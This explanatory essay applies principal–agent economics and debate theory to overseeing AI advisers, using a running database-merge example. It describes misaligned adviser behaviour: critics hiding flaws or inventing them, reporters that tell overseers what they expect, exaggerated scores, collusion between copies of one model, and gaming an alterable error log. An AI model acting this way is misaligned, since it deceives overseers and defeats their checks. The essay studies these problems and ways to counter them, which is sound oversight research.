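Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the adviser has no log, and it can't prove that it has none. Unravelling now stops early, with the adviser hiding every figure below 60%. When the adviser is silent, the overseer is 60% confident, because half of the silences come from an adviser with no log, where the average confidence is 70%, and half from an adviser hiding a figure that averages 50%. An adviser with a figure of 55% therefore does better to say nothing. At the original stakes, the overseer would still reject the change. But if approving a flawed change meant a loss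 of 1 instead of 3, the overseer would need only 50% confidence and would approve proposals when the adviser was silent, including some the adviser knew were more likely flawed than safe.

The adviser's motives matter again when the overseer doesn't know whether the adviser is informed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that in this case, a receiver does strictly better with a sender whose interests are closer to their own, unless the receiver treats silence as a sign of the most extreme possible state.

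In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game for AI models in which a sender mixes checkable and uncheckable statements, and a receiver pays to verify some of them. They illustrate it with an insurance claim that reports a lab test but omits the patient's risk factors. The AI screening the claim notices the omission, misinterprets it as a sign of severe symptoms, and assesses the claim too favourably. Being suspicious of omissions helps only if the receiver has a good idea of what the sender is likely to be hiding.

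In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An adviser could likewise select the results it shows to an overseer who has time to read only three. If a flawed script passes 90% of tests, an adviser that has run fifty can almost always show three passes, so those passes are almost no evidence of safety. They would be some evidence if the overseer had chosen the three tests in advance.

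### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

Unravelling also requires that an adviser with good news can prove it, which is often impossible when the good news is that a script has no flaws. Suppose the script will merge 10,000 pairs of records, and a flawed script would get ten wrong. If the overseer checks 100 pairs at random and finds them all correct, their confidence that the script is flawless rises only from 70% to 72%, because a flawed script would pass that check 90% of the time. They would need to check about 250 pairs to reach the 75% required for approval. Correct pairs that the adviser picked would be even weaker evidence, because it could find thousands of them even if the script were flawed.

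Proving that a proposal has a flaw is easier than proving that it has none, and this affects which biases the overseer can tolerate in an adviser. If only flaws can be proved, an adviser biased toward approval has no reason to reveal the flaws it finds and no way to prove that it found none. An adviser biased toward rejection will reveal every flaw it finds, so if it is skilled and has searched, its silence is evidence that the proposal is sound. However, some flaws take a long argument to explain, and the overseer may be unable to check all of it.

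### A critic that wants rejection

Suppose the overseer of the database change consults a critic that always wants rejection. It finds 80% of real flaws and cannot fake any. The overseer rejects the change when the critic shows a flaw and approves it otherwise. They approve all the safe changes, which are 70% of the total, and the flawed changes that the critic missed, which are 6%. When the critic finds nothing, the overseer can be 0.7/0.76, or 92%, confident. The critic is worth

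0.7 − 0.06 × 3 = 0.52 per proposal.

Perfect advice would be worth 0.7. If the overseer couldn't check the critic's claims, the critic would call every change flawed, and its advice would be worth nothing.

A critic that has an interest in rejection also has an incentive to invent flaws when it finds none, unless it loses something by doing so. Suppose it always invents a flaw in such cases, and the overseer, after checking, believes the invented flaw 10% of the time. The overseer then rejects a tenth of the changes they would otherwise have approved, so the critic's value falls by a tenth, to about 0.47. The overseer also has more to check, because this critic alleges a flaw in every change, while a critic that can't fake flaws does so in 24% of them. If each check subtracts 0.1 from the value, checking every change brings the net value down to 0.37.

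The critic's value falls much faster if the critic can make several allegations about each change. If the critic makes *n* independent false allegations and the overseer believes each with probability *f*, the overseer rejects them all with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Before subtracting the effort of checking, the critic's value is 0.52 × (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Chance that the overseer believes an invented flaw | Value with one allegation | Value with five | Value with ten |
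|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At worst, the overseer in this example rejects everything, as they would have done without advice. An overseer who would normally approve can end up worse off with a critic. If 90% of changes were safe, approving all of them would be worth 0.6 per proposal, and a critic that finds 80% of flaws and can't invent any would raise this to 0.84. If the critic instead alleges a flaw in every change, inventing one when it finds none, and the overseer believes more than about 29% of the invented flaws, rejecting every change with a convincing allegation is worth less than 0.6. The overseer should then ignore the critic, even though some of its allegations are true.

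Too much distrust also does harm. In the game used in *Four Bridges* (2026), one AI agent knows which room is deadly and three others do not. In the 79 runs where the informed agent acted honestly, the other agents entered the deadly room 44% of the time if they had expressed scepticism about its warnings, and 21% of the time if they had not. This is a correlation, so the scepticism may not have caused all of the difference. But the result suggests that an honest critic should give the overseer something to check, such as the two customer records, rather than rely on a general warning.

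### A misaligned critic that sometimes slips

A critic whose goal is to get the code approved has an incentive to hide flaws. If developers train it on simple tasks with flaws planted by people, it might learn to report flaws that look human-made and stay silent about those that only an AI would write. The overseer can't find those flaws by reading the code, but could check one if the critic explained it.

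Such a critic can still help if its behaviour is partly random. Language models usually sample their words from a range of possibilities, so a critic that mostly hides a flaw might still explain it in 1% of attempts. If the overseer asks for 300 independent reviews, the chance that at least one explains the flaw is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If none of the reviews raises a convincing false alarm, this procedure would be worth about 0.66 per database change, not counting the work of checking. That is more than the value of honest reports from the critic that finds 80% of flaws. Training won't reliably remove such slips, because on most tasks a slip in 1% of attempts has no measurable effect on a model's score.

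The overseer can recognise a correct explanation of a flaw, so it is enough for the adviser to produce one in 300 attempts. Slips by the proposer don't help in the same way. If a malicious proposer wrote a sound script 1% of the time, the overseer couldn't tell which script was sound.

The argument has several limits, the first of which is false alarms. If each review of a safe script had a 0.1% chance of producing a convincing but false explanation, 300 reviews would produce at least one such explanation for 26% of safe scripts, and the procedure's value would fall to about 0.47. At 1%, false explanations would be as common as true ones, and the procedure would be worthless.

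The reviews must also be independent. A critic that reveals 1% of flaws on average might reveal the same 1% every time it is asked and never reveal the others, so repeating the question would uncover nothing new. Uncertainty about which flaws people planted would not make a calculating critic occasionally reveal a real one either. If it thought a flaw was probably not a test, it would do best to hide that flaw every time.

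Finally, a critic that can reread and discard drafts before the overseer sees them can catch its own slips. Overseers therefore have a reason to insist on seeing everything the critic writes, though reading 300 full reviews of each database change would defeat the purpose of having an adviser. Developers might instead use the checked reviews to train a detector that takes less work to use, but they would need to make sure it doesn't learn to hide flaws too.

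### Two advisers whose claims cannot be checked

A second adviser sometimes helps even when neither can offer evidence. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan extended the cheap-talk model to a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. A single round of advice from opposed experts still does not reveal everything they know, but a longer debate with rebuttals can.

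Agreement between two advisers with the same bias is weak evidence that either is honest, even if they report separately and at the same time. Suppose both want the script to merge 12 percentage points more of the duplicate records than is best for the overseer, and the overseer follows the lower of their two recommendations. If the best share is 40% and one adviser reports it honestly, the other gains nothing by reporting 52%. But if both report 52%, the overseer follows them, and both advisers get exactly what they want.

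Opposed biases help in this theory because each adviser's preferred share still rises and falls with the truth. If one adviser wanted every change approved and the other wanted every change rejected, neither would vary its message, and without evidence the overseer would learn nothing from their disagreement.

Advisers can reveal much more when a decision has several dimensions. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that two advisers can generally reveal everything, however large their conflicts of interest with the decision maker. Suppose the overseer must choose both what share of the duplicates to merge and what share of the deleted rows to keep in a backup. In the simplest case, one adviser is biased only about merging and the other only about backups. The overseer believes each adviser only on the subject where it has no bias, so neither can influence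 the choice it wants to distort.

The method still works if both advisers are biased on both questions, as long as their biases point in different directions. Let *x* be the best share to merge and *y* the best share to back up. The first adviser wants *x* to be 0.2 higher and *y* 0.1 higher, while the second wants *x* to be 0.1 higher and *y* 0.2 higher. The overseer asks the first adviser only for *x* + 2*y* and the second only for 2*x* + *y*, then solves the two equations. If *x* is 0.4 and *y* is 0.5, the honest answers are 1.4 and 1.3. If the first adviser reports 1.7 instead, the overseer merges 0.3 and backs up 0.7. The adviser wanted 0.6 for each, so its lie leaves the backup share as far from its target as the honest answer would and moves the merged share further away. Whatever the first adviser reports, the overseer's choice stays on the line 2*x* + *y* = 1.3, and the honest answer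 gives the point on that line that the adviser likes best.

The overseer needs to know the direction of each adviser's bias, but not its size. According to a 1999 draft of Battaglini's paper, the result holds even if advisers occasionally make mistakes, and with payoffs like these, advisers that talk beforehand cannot agree on a lie that both would want to stick to. But the construction fails if the biases point in the same direction, as they might for two copies of one model. The draft also assumes that the quantities have no upper or lower limits. If the quantities are shares, which must lie between 0 and 1, two reports might combine into an impossible answer, and the overseer would know that someone had lied but not who.

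Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that communication is also limited because what an adviser says about one dimension often reveals something about others. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, gave human senders and receivers in a laboratory a small version of Battaglini's problem, with two possibilities on each dimension. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one, but how much they got depended on whether a sender and receiver had the same interests on a given dimension and on how many messages the sender could choose from.

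### Competition between AI advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked when several misaligned AIs could serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned AI. Their main condition is that some weighted sum of the AIs' payoffs, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's payoff. Suppose an overseer values a safe approval at +1 and a flawed one at −3. Two advisers also value a safe approval at +1, but one values a flawed approval at −1 and the other at −5. The average of their payoffs equals the overseer's, so the condition holds although neither adviser is aligned. If they valued a flawed approval at −1 and −2, no such combination would work, because both would be too tolerant of flaws.

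When the condition holds and the user picks the single best AI after an evaluation period, the user does nearly as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned AI. The theorem assumes that developers commit to how their models will respond and that the user can work out how well each model would serve them. In one test of the condition, Collina and colleagues used a model with one prompt to represent a person and 100 rephrasings of the prompt to represent misaligned AIs. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted combination matched the "person" substantially better than any single AI did. The rephrasings led to different errors, which could partly cancel out. Advisers from different companies may make more similar errors if the companies train them on similar data and reward them for the same things.

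Simulated markets give a reason for caution. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) had AI models play experts who know which service a customer needs, and customers who don't. In theory, competition can keep experts honest if customers can verify which service they received. In the simulations, no AI customer approached an expert when this verification was possible, and competition did not appear to make the experts more honest.

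### An overseer who ignores what is missing

Opposed advisers most help an overseer who lacks the scepticism that unravelling requires. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied competition between parties who supply verifiable information. A sophisticated decision maker who knows the parties' preferences and which facts to ask about may not need competition. Competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated one, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

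Suppose the overseer of the database change believes any evidence they can confirm and never asks what is missing. An adviser that wants approval shows them a few correctly merged records, and they approve every change, for an average of −0.2. Adding a critic that wants rejection, finds 80% of flaws and cannot fake any raises the average to 0.52. The overseer doesn't need to understand either adviser's motives, because the critic shows what the first adviser leaves out. If the second adviser also wanted approval, the average would stay at −0.2, however much evidence the two showed.

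## What the adviser is rewarded for

The overseer has so far had to take the adviser's interests as given. But developers choose the reward that shapes an AI adviser's interests, so they can look for one that makes its knowledge useful, much as an employer decides how to pay an expert. They can base the reward on the overseer's approval of the advice, the decision the overseer reaches, or how well the advice matches what later happens.

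In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) point out a limit to the comparison with an employee. A human consultant may want a project to succeed because success will look good on a résumé. A deployed AI usually sees only its conversation with the user, so they model its payoff as depending on the conversation and the facts, not on what the user does afterwards. Developers can partly change this by waiting to see what happens before they score the conversation.

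### Rewarding advice that the overseer approves of

The easiest way to reward an adviser is to ask people to rate its advice as soon as they have read it. Immorlica and colleagues show that a reward for seeming helpful can make advice worthless even if the AI never states a falsehood. In their example, a user chooses between product A, which is worth 0 to them, and product B, which has two hidden features, each equally likely to be present or absent. B is worth 2 if it has both features and −1 otherwise. The AI knows whether each feature is present but may describe only one. Its reward is the amount by which that one fact, taken at face value, would raise the user's expected payoff.

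If the AI reveals that a feature is absent, the user buys A, as they would have done anyway, and the AI gets no reward. If it reveals that a feature is present, B's expected value rises to ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, and the AI gets a reward of 0.5. The AI therefore names a present feature whenever there is one, which is in three cases out of four. A user who understands this learns only that B has at least one of the two features, so B's expected value is ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0, the same as A's. An AI that named an absent feature whenever there was one would be worth 0.5 on average to the same user.

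A harder problem arises when the people who rate the advice can't tell whether it is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose forecast footage looks best. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the footage still looks fine. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering. The researchers therefore want to train a *reporter*, a component added to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

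*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers training the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training, because they give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for instance, the translator searches the points until it finds the diamond. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. The two disagree when the camera shows a diamond that is gone, because the simulator says it is still there.

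Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. Suppose experts label 1,000 old database changes as safe or flawed and get 20 wrong. The direct translator loses marks for contradicting the experts on those 20, while the simulator copies the errors and gets a perfect score. An overseer who consulted the simulator would get the conclusion they would probably have reached themselves, but it would look like expert advice.

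Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the simulator, but they look for methods that would work even in the worst case. Simple repairs tend to fail this standard. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator would ignore most of that state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward without being any more truthful, by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

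### Rewarding accuracy

If the overseer eventually finds out whether each change was safe, developers can score the adviser against that outcome. Suppose the adviser reports a probability *r* that the change is safe. The Brier score, which came from weather forecasting, penalises it by the squared error: (1 − *r*)² if the change proves safe and *r*² if it proves flawed. An adviser that really believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of

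*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The adviser can't change the last term, which reflects its own uncertainty. The other term is zero only when *r* = *p*, so the adviser does best to report exactly what it believes. If developers used the plain distance between report and outcome instead of its square, an adviser 70% confident would do best to report 100%.

The formula also gives the penalty for a lie, (*r* − *p*)², which is very small for small lies. The overseer of the database change approves at 75% confidence, so an adviser that believes 70% and wants approval need only report 75%, and would lose 0.05² = 0.0025 of the score's weight in its reward. An adviser that believes 40% would lose 0.35² = 0.1225. The score therefore deters gross exaggeration but does little about borderline cases, where a small exaggeration changes the decision.

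The harm from this depends on how much the adviser values approval relative to the score. The table assumes that the overseer takes the adviser's reports at face value and, as before, that the adviser's confidence is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 100%.

| Value of an approval to the adviser, as a share of the score's weight | Lowest belief that it reports as 75% or more | Value of its advice per proposal |
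|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.21 |
| 0.0025 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 65% | 0.18 |
| 0.0225 | 60% | 0.13 |
| 0.0625 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 0.1225 | 40% | −0.20 |

An overseer who knows how much the adviser values approval can correct for it, which was impossible with cheap talk. If an approval is worth 0.01, the adviser will exaggerate by up to 10 points, so the overseer should approve only at a reported 85% or more. An adviser whose true estimate is below 75% would then lose more score by lying than it would gain from the approval, and the advice is worth 0.21 again. This works until an approval is worth a sixteenth of the score's weight, when the overseer has to require a report of 100% and can't raise the threshold any further.

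Accuracy is also not enough to make an adviser fit to decide on its own. In the theory that Herrmann and colleagues build on, a person should hand decisions to an expert exactly when they expect the expert to be more accurate than they are under scores of this kind, but this holds only if the person and the expert have the same values.

### When there is no outcome to score

The overseer never finds out whether a rejected change would have worked, so the adviser's reward for rejected changes has to be set without a score. The two obvious schemes both create a bias. If the adviser earns 1 minus its penalty on approved changes and nothing on rejected ones, it does best by getting everything approved. For a change it thinks is only 40% likely to be safe, reporting 75% to get it approved earns an expected 0.64, while an honest report gets it rejected and earns nothing. If the adviser instead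 loses the penalty on approved changes and nothing on rejected ones, it can avoid any loss by getting every doubtful change rejected, including those it thinks are 95% likely to be safe.

A fixed reward for each rejected change can remove the bias. If an adviser believes a change has a 75% chance of being good and reports that number, its expected reward is 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.8125. If the reward for a rejection is also 0.8125, the adviser does better with approval when its belief is above 75% and with rejection when it is below. But the adviser then gets the same reward for any number low enough to get the change rejected, so the overseer can't tell whether it believes the chance is 70% or 40%.

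The overseer could keep those numbers unbiased by running one rejected change in fifty, chosen at random, and counting its score fifty times. At the stakes assumed here, this loses little. The average rejected change is 57.5% likely to be safe, so running one loses 0.7 on average, or 0.014 per rejection. But nobody would run a suspect script for a company-wide migration just to keep an adviser's statistics complete. Running it on a copy of the database is safer, although some flaws appear only in live use.

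Outcomes can also arrive too late for rewarding the adviser. A customer wrongly merged with another might notice only when somebody else's invoice arrives, months after the developers have finished training the adviser. *Motivating Agents to Acquire Information* starts from this delay and suggests motivating advisers through their wish to influence the decision instead of through performance pay. To do this, the decision-maker makes the final decision unusually sensitive to the information that two advisers jointly provide.

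Scores also favour outcomes that are easy to measure. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives the example of a postal service that cuts its costs without slowing delivery but makes more mistakes as a result. Similarly, an adviser scored on errors found within a week would have little reason to look for errors that take longer to appear. If the only evidence about the outcome is an error log that the script can alter, the adviser can score well by predicting what the log will show. The predictor in the diamond vault likewise predicts the camera footage accurately, but people still don't know whether the diamond is there.

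### Scoring advisers against each other

Some schemes, which economists call *peer prediction*, don't need outcomes. They score each adviser by how well its report predicts another adviser's. Suppose two advisers examine every script separately and each reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. Since 70% of scripts are safe, an adviser that finds a script safe should expect the other to report "safe" with probability 74%. If it finds the script flawed, that probability is 42%. The overseer asks only for a verdict, converts it into the matching forecast, and uses the Brier score to compare the forecast with the other adviser's report. As long as the other adviser is honest, a false verdict produces a false forecast and adds about (0.74 − 0.42)² = 0.10 to the expected penalty.

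Honesty is stable under this scheme, but two advisers can get a lower penalty by both being dishonest. Two honest advisers have an average penalty of about 0.21. If both call every script safe, the event that each forecasts at 74% is certain to happen, and the penalty falls to 0.07.

The overseer can fix this by rewarding two advisers for how often they agree on the same script, minus how often their reports on different scripts agree. Honest advisers agree 68% of the time on the same script and 53% of the time on different ones, so they earn 15 points. Advisers that always say "safe" agree every time in both cases and earn nothing. But if both advisers call long scripts flawed and short ones safe, and half of the scripts are long, they agree every time on the same script and half the time on different ones. This earns them 50 points, more than three times the reward for honesty.

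Human reviewers who can't talk to each other might never settle on script length, but two copies of one model could do so without communicating, because they share habits and would drift in the same direction during training. Peer prediction therefore suits advisers whose errors are unrelated and who have only the truth about the script in common. That is a strong assumption for AI systems trained on similar data, and the scheme gives the overseer no way to test it.

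### Paying for the decision

Developers can always observe the overseer's decision. Basing rewards on it can be a good way to make advisers search for evidence, provided that two of them are rewarded for opposite decisions. With a single adviser, it seems the worst of the three rewards, since an adviser rewarded for approvals will argue for approval. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) develops the argument for rewarding opposite decisions, and Tirole's 1993 paper contains a simple version of it.

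Suppose the overseer can run the whole script, scrap it, or run a small trial. They run the whole script if they see evidence for it and none against, scrap it if they see evidence against it and none for, and otherwise run the trial. Looking for evidence on either side takes an adviser 1 unit of effort and succeeds with probability *x* = 0.6. The overseer can't write a contract that describes good evidence in advance, so the adviser's reward can depend only on the decision.

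A single adviser will not search on both sides under any such contract. If it searches on one side, it has a 60% chance of moving the overseer away from the trial. If it searches on both, the chance falls to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, because it must find exactly one piece of evidence. Two pieces cancel out, and the adviser looks as if it had done nothing. Paying more for one decision than the other doesn't help. Tirole shows that the problem arises whenever *x* is above one-half.

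The overseer can get a search on both sides by using two advocates and rewarding each only if its own side wins. An advocate wins when it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If a search takes 1 unit of effort, a reward of 1/0.24, or about 4.2, exactly covers that effort on average. In general, the reward is *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)], where *K* is the effort a search takes and *x* is the probability that it finds evidence.

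The order of the searches matters too. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) divides the available time into two periods. If both advocates search throughout, one may find evidence early, after which its opponent can no longer win outright and has no reason to continue. To keep the opponent searching, the decision-maker has to reward it when the trial goes ahead, and the opponent will sometimes collect that reward without having searched. If the second advocate instead waits for the first to finish, the decision-maker can set the second's reward to suit what the first found, and doesn't have to reward an advocate that hasn't searched. But waiting makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. Rewarding an AI that hasn't searched would be wasteful, and in training it would also strengthen the habit of not searching.

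Beniers and colleagues give a further reason to take turns when there are only two options. An overseer who will reject the database change unless they hear something in its favour should ask for the favourable evidence first. They need a critic only if that evidence would change their mind.

Using advocates also has a drawback that Tirole's simple version leaves out. An advocate looking for favourable evidence may find unfavourable evidence and hide it. The overseer may then settle for the trial because one side is hiding a flaw and the other has found nothing. Developers can create a similar opposition by training a critic to win whenever the proposer loses. Experiments with this method have produced mixed results.

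### When the proposer can reward the adviser

All of these rewards depend on nobody else offering the adviser a better one. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper behind an influential 1986 article, studies organisations in which a supervisor watches an agent on a principal's behalf. It argues that the supervisor and agent may form a coalition, which can greatly reduce both the effort that goes into supervision and the information that reaches the principal.

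Consider the critic described earlier, which finds 80% of flaws, cannot fake any and is worth 0.52 per proposal. Suppose it now cares only about its reward, and the overseer pays it an amount *s* for every flaw it proves. The proposer gains *G* when a flawed change goes through and can offer the critic some of that gain for its silence. Secret favours are clumsy, so only a fraction *k* of what the proposer gives up reaches the critic. The critic reports the flaw as long as

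*s* ≥ *kG*.

If the gain *G* is 2 and half of it gets through, the overseer must pay 1 for each proven flaw. The critic proves a flaw in 24% of proposals, so the payments average 0.24 per proposal and the overseer keeps 0.28. If the whole gain gets through, the payment per flaw must be 2, the average rises to 0.48, and the overseer keeps only 0.04. Once *kG* exceeds about 2.2, the overseer is better off without a critic.

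Tirole's 1993 paper describes a cheaper remedy, which is to reduce what the corrupting party stands to gain. Governments do this when they replace an official's judgement with fixed rules. An overseer could do it by requiring a backup that makes every merge reversible, so that a proposer gains less by hiding a flaw. The paper also notes that an interest group has more influence when it benefits from suppressing information. A proposer with a flawed script needs the critic only to stay silent, but one with a sound script wants the evidence published, so the overseer doesn't need to give the critic an extra reward for favourable reports.

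When the critic is an AI, developers could make *s* enormous, because raising a training reward costs no money. But a larger reward for reporting flaws gives the critic more reason to invent them. The reward also stops when training ends, so a deployed critic will report flaws only if training made it inclined to do so in situations like the one it faces, including those where silence would help a proposer.

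The proposer doesn't need to bribe the critic, either. If developers reward both systems when the joint task is finished, the critic gains directly from approving a flawed proposal. Nothing is lost in a transfer between them, so *k* is 1. Copies of one model have the same weights (the numerical settings that training produces), so each can predict what the other will do without any agreement. A model may also be disposed to help other AI systems, as some experiments with current models suggest. In that case, a preference takes the place of the bribe in Tirole's theory. The overseer can't overcome that preference after deployment by offering a larger reward, and can only choose a different adviser or train this one differently.

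### An adviser without goals

Developers might try to build an adviser that has no interests, instead of balancing the interests of one that does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and takes no actions. When used as a guardrail, it estimates the harm that another AI's proposed action would do, and the surrounding software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

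Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal argument for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train the predictor to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from its data. The data are "epistemically contextualized", which roughly means that they separate what somebody asserted from what is true. An engineer's comment that a script is safe would enter the data as something an engineer wrote. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a further feature, consequence-invariant training, in which a prediction's effects on the world do not influence how training adjusts the predictor.

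These features address two faults of the earlier rewards. An adviser that gains nothing from approval has no reason to report 75% when its estimate is 70%. If it also distinguishes what people say from what is true, it has a better chance of becoming a direct translator rather than a human simulator. But so far the argument for the design assumes a predictor that comes close to the Bayesian ideal. An overseer would still need evidence that a particular trained system comes that close, and such evidence is scarcest for proposals whose outcomes nobody can check.

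Even if the predictor has no goals, the proposer still does. If the predictor wrongly passes 1% of flawed scripts and its errors are independent, a proposer that can submit 100 different versions of a flawed script has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concern misalignment within the predictor and don't prevent someone from making it part of a system that pursues goals. The 2025 paper called for more research on whether the guardrail would hold against an AI that hides its goals or behaviour. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls. That seems right for the database change too, where limiting resubmissions would help more than slightly improving the predictor's accuracy.

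### How far principal–agent theory applies to AI

Economists developed most of this theory for people and firms, and AI researchers have argued about whether it also applies to AI. Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might learn to seek influence, game every standard people set for them and eventually take control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this fear doesn't fit the large economic literature on agents who fail their principals. Economists measure such failures by *agency rents*, the gains an agent makes beyond what it would need to do the job.

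*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) examined Hanson's argument and found that existing results don't easily support or refute it. Economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and their conclusions often change when the assumptions change slightly. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure, because hiring an agent is only one part of the scenarios that worry AI researchers. Carlier and Davidson still thought extended models could help estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents might gain.

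Commenters on the post took up both points. One saw little reason to think the model itself was unsuitable, but thought nobody had yet used it in ways relevant to AI risk. Another doubted that imperfect monitoring alone could give an agent rents. Someone replied that a principal who could see everything would write a contract that punished shirking. The advocates that Beniers and colleagues describe, for example, earn rents because the decision-maker can't see whether they searched and can't fine them when they didn't.

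Later work uses the theory more readily. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals, the two ingredients of agency theory, are both present when AI agents work for people or for each other. It adds that some recent terms for AI scheming, such as "covert subversion", describe behaviour that economists had already defined. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses a different branch of economics, which starts from the fact that contracts between people rarely cover every contingency, and perhaps never can. A training reward has the same gaps. For example, developers who score an adviser against an error log have probably not specified what it should do if it finds that the log is wrong.

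Carlier and Davidson's warning about fragile models applies to much of the arithmetic above. The Brier score rewards honesty however clever the adviser is, as long as somebody observes the outcome and the adviser has no goal besides its score. The collusion-proof reward requires an estimate of what the proposer would gain, which an overseer who can't follow the proposal may get badly wrong. *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, a reply to Hanson, points out that his use of the literature depends on institutions or rivals catching and punishing agents who abuse their position. Human agents also betray their principals when they expect to escape detection. However the adviser is rewarded, someone must still be able to tell, at least some of the time, that its advice was bad.

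## Computational theory of checking an argument step by step

An overseer who can't judge a whole proposal may still be able to judge a single step in the argument for it. Computer scientists have studied how an overseer could use this ability to settle questions far too hard for them to answer alone, either by having two AIs argue against each other or by questioning one AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known method, a zero-sum game between two AIs. Both see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

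### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither AI lists other considerations, such as beaches or average temperatures. If both debaters are strong, each picks the point most likely to win, so the line they follow is evidence about the arguments they leave out. Similarly, a novice can't tell which of two moves in the board game Go is better, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

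The method is most precise when the dispute is about a calculation. Suppose the overseer of the database change needs to know the total credit eight customers will hold after the merge. The true balances are 40, 25, 10, 35, 60, 15, 20 and 45, which add up to 250, but the proposer says 260. The proposer must split its total into a subtotal for each half of the customers, and the critic picks the subtotal it says is false. They repeat this until one record is left.

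| Round | Proposer's claim | Proposer's split | Half the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight total 260 | 110 + 150 | Last four (truly 140) |
| 2 | Last four total 150 | 75 + 75 | Last two (truly 65) |
| 3 | Last two total 75 | 20 + 55 | Eighth customer (truly 45) |

The overseer looks up the eighth customer, finds 45 instead of 55, and rules against the proposer. That takes three additions and one look-up. The proposer could have put the error elsewhere, but a false total always leaves at least one false half. If the proposer had given the true total and true halves, the critic could not have won, because every path would have ended at a correct record.

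The reduction in the overseer's work grows with the size of the problem. For 1,048,576 customers, the two sides need only 20 splits, and the overseer still looks up one record. If a single record were wrong, a random check of 100 records would find it about once in 10,000 tries. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies this human effort and measures it by debate query complexity.

Halving helps when the false claim is about a whole, such as a total, and no single record contradicts it. If a single record does contradict the claim, the critic can show that record to the overseer.

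### What the PSPACE result means

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using problem classes from complexity theory. A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P, which a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI supplies evidence and the judge checks it, they can settle questions in NP, such as whether a partly filled Sudoku grid has a solution. If a second AI argues against the first, the judge can settle whether there is a claim that no reply defeats. Each further statement lets the judge settle questions with one more layer of claim or reply. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go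 with a limited number of turns is one example.

"AI safety via debate" proves that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every such problem can be rewritten as a game in which one side tries to make a simple test succeed and the other tries to make it fail.

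The theorem does not show that a person could judge such a debate. It assumes that the judge is an error-free algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Training might never lead real models to play that way. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that experiments must show whether people judge well enough. They also point out that many judgements require weighing several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. A debater could summarise all the evidence and let its opponent attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are unsure that this would work when the evidence doesn't combine as simply as numbers in a sum.

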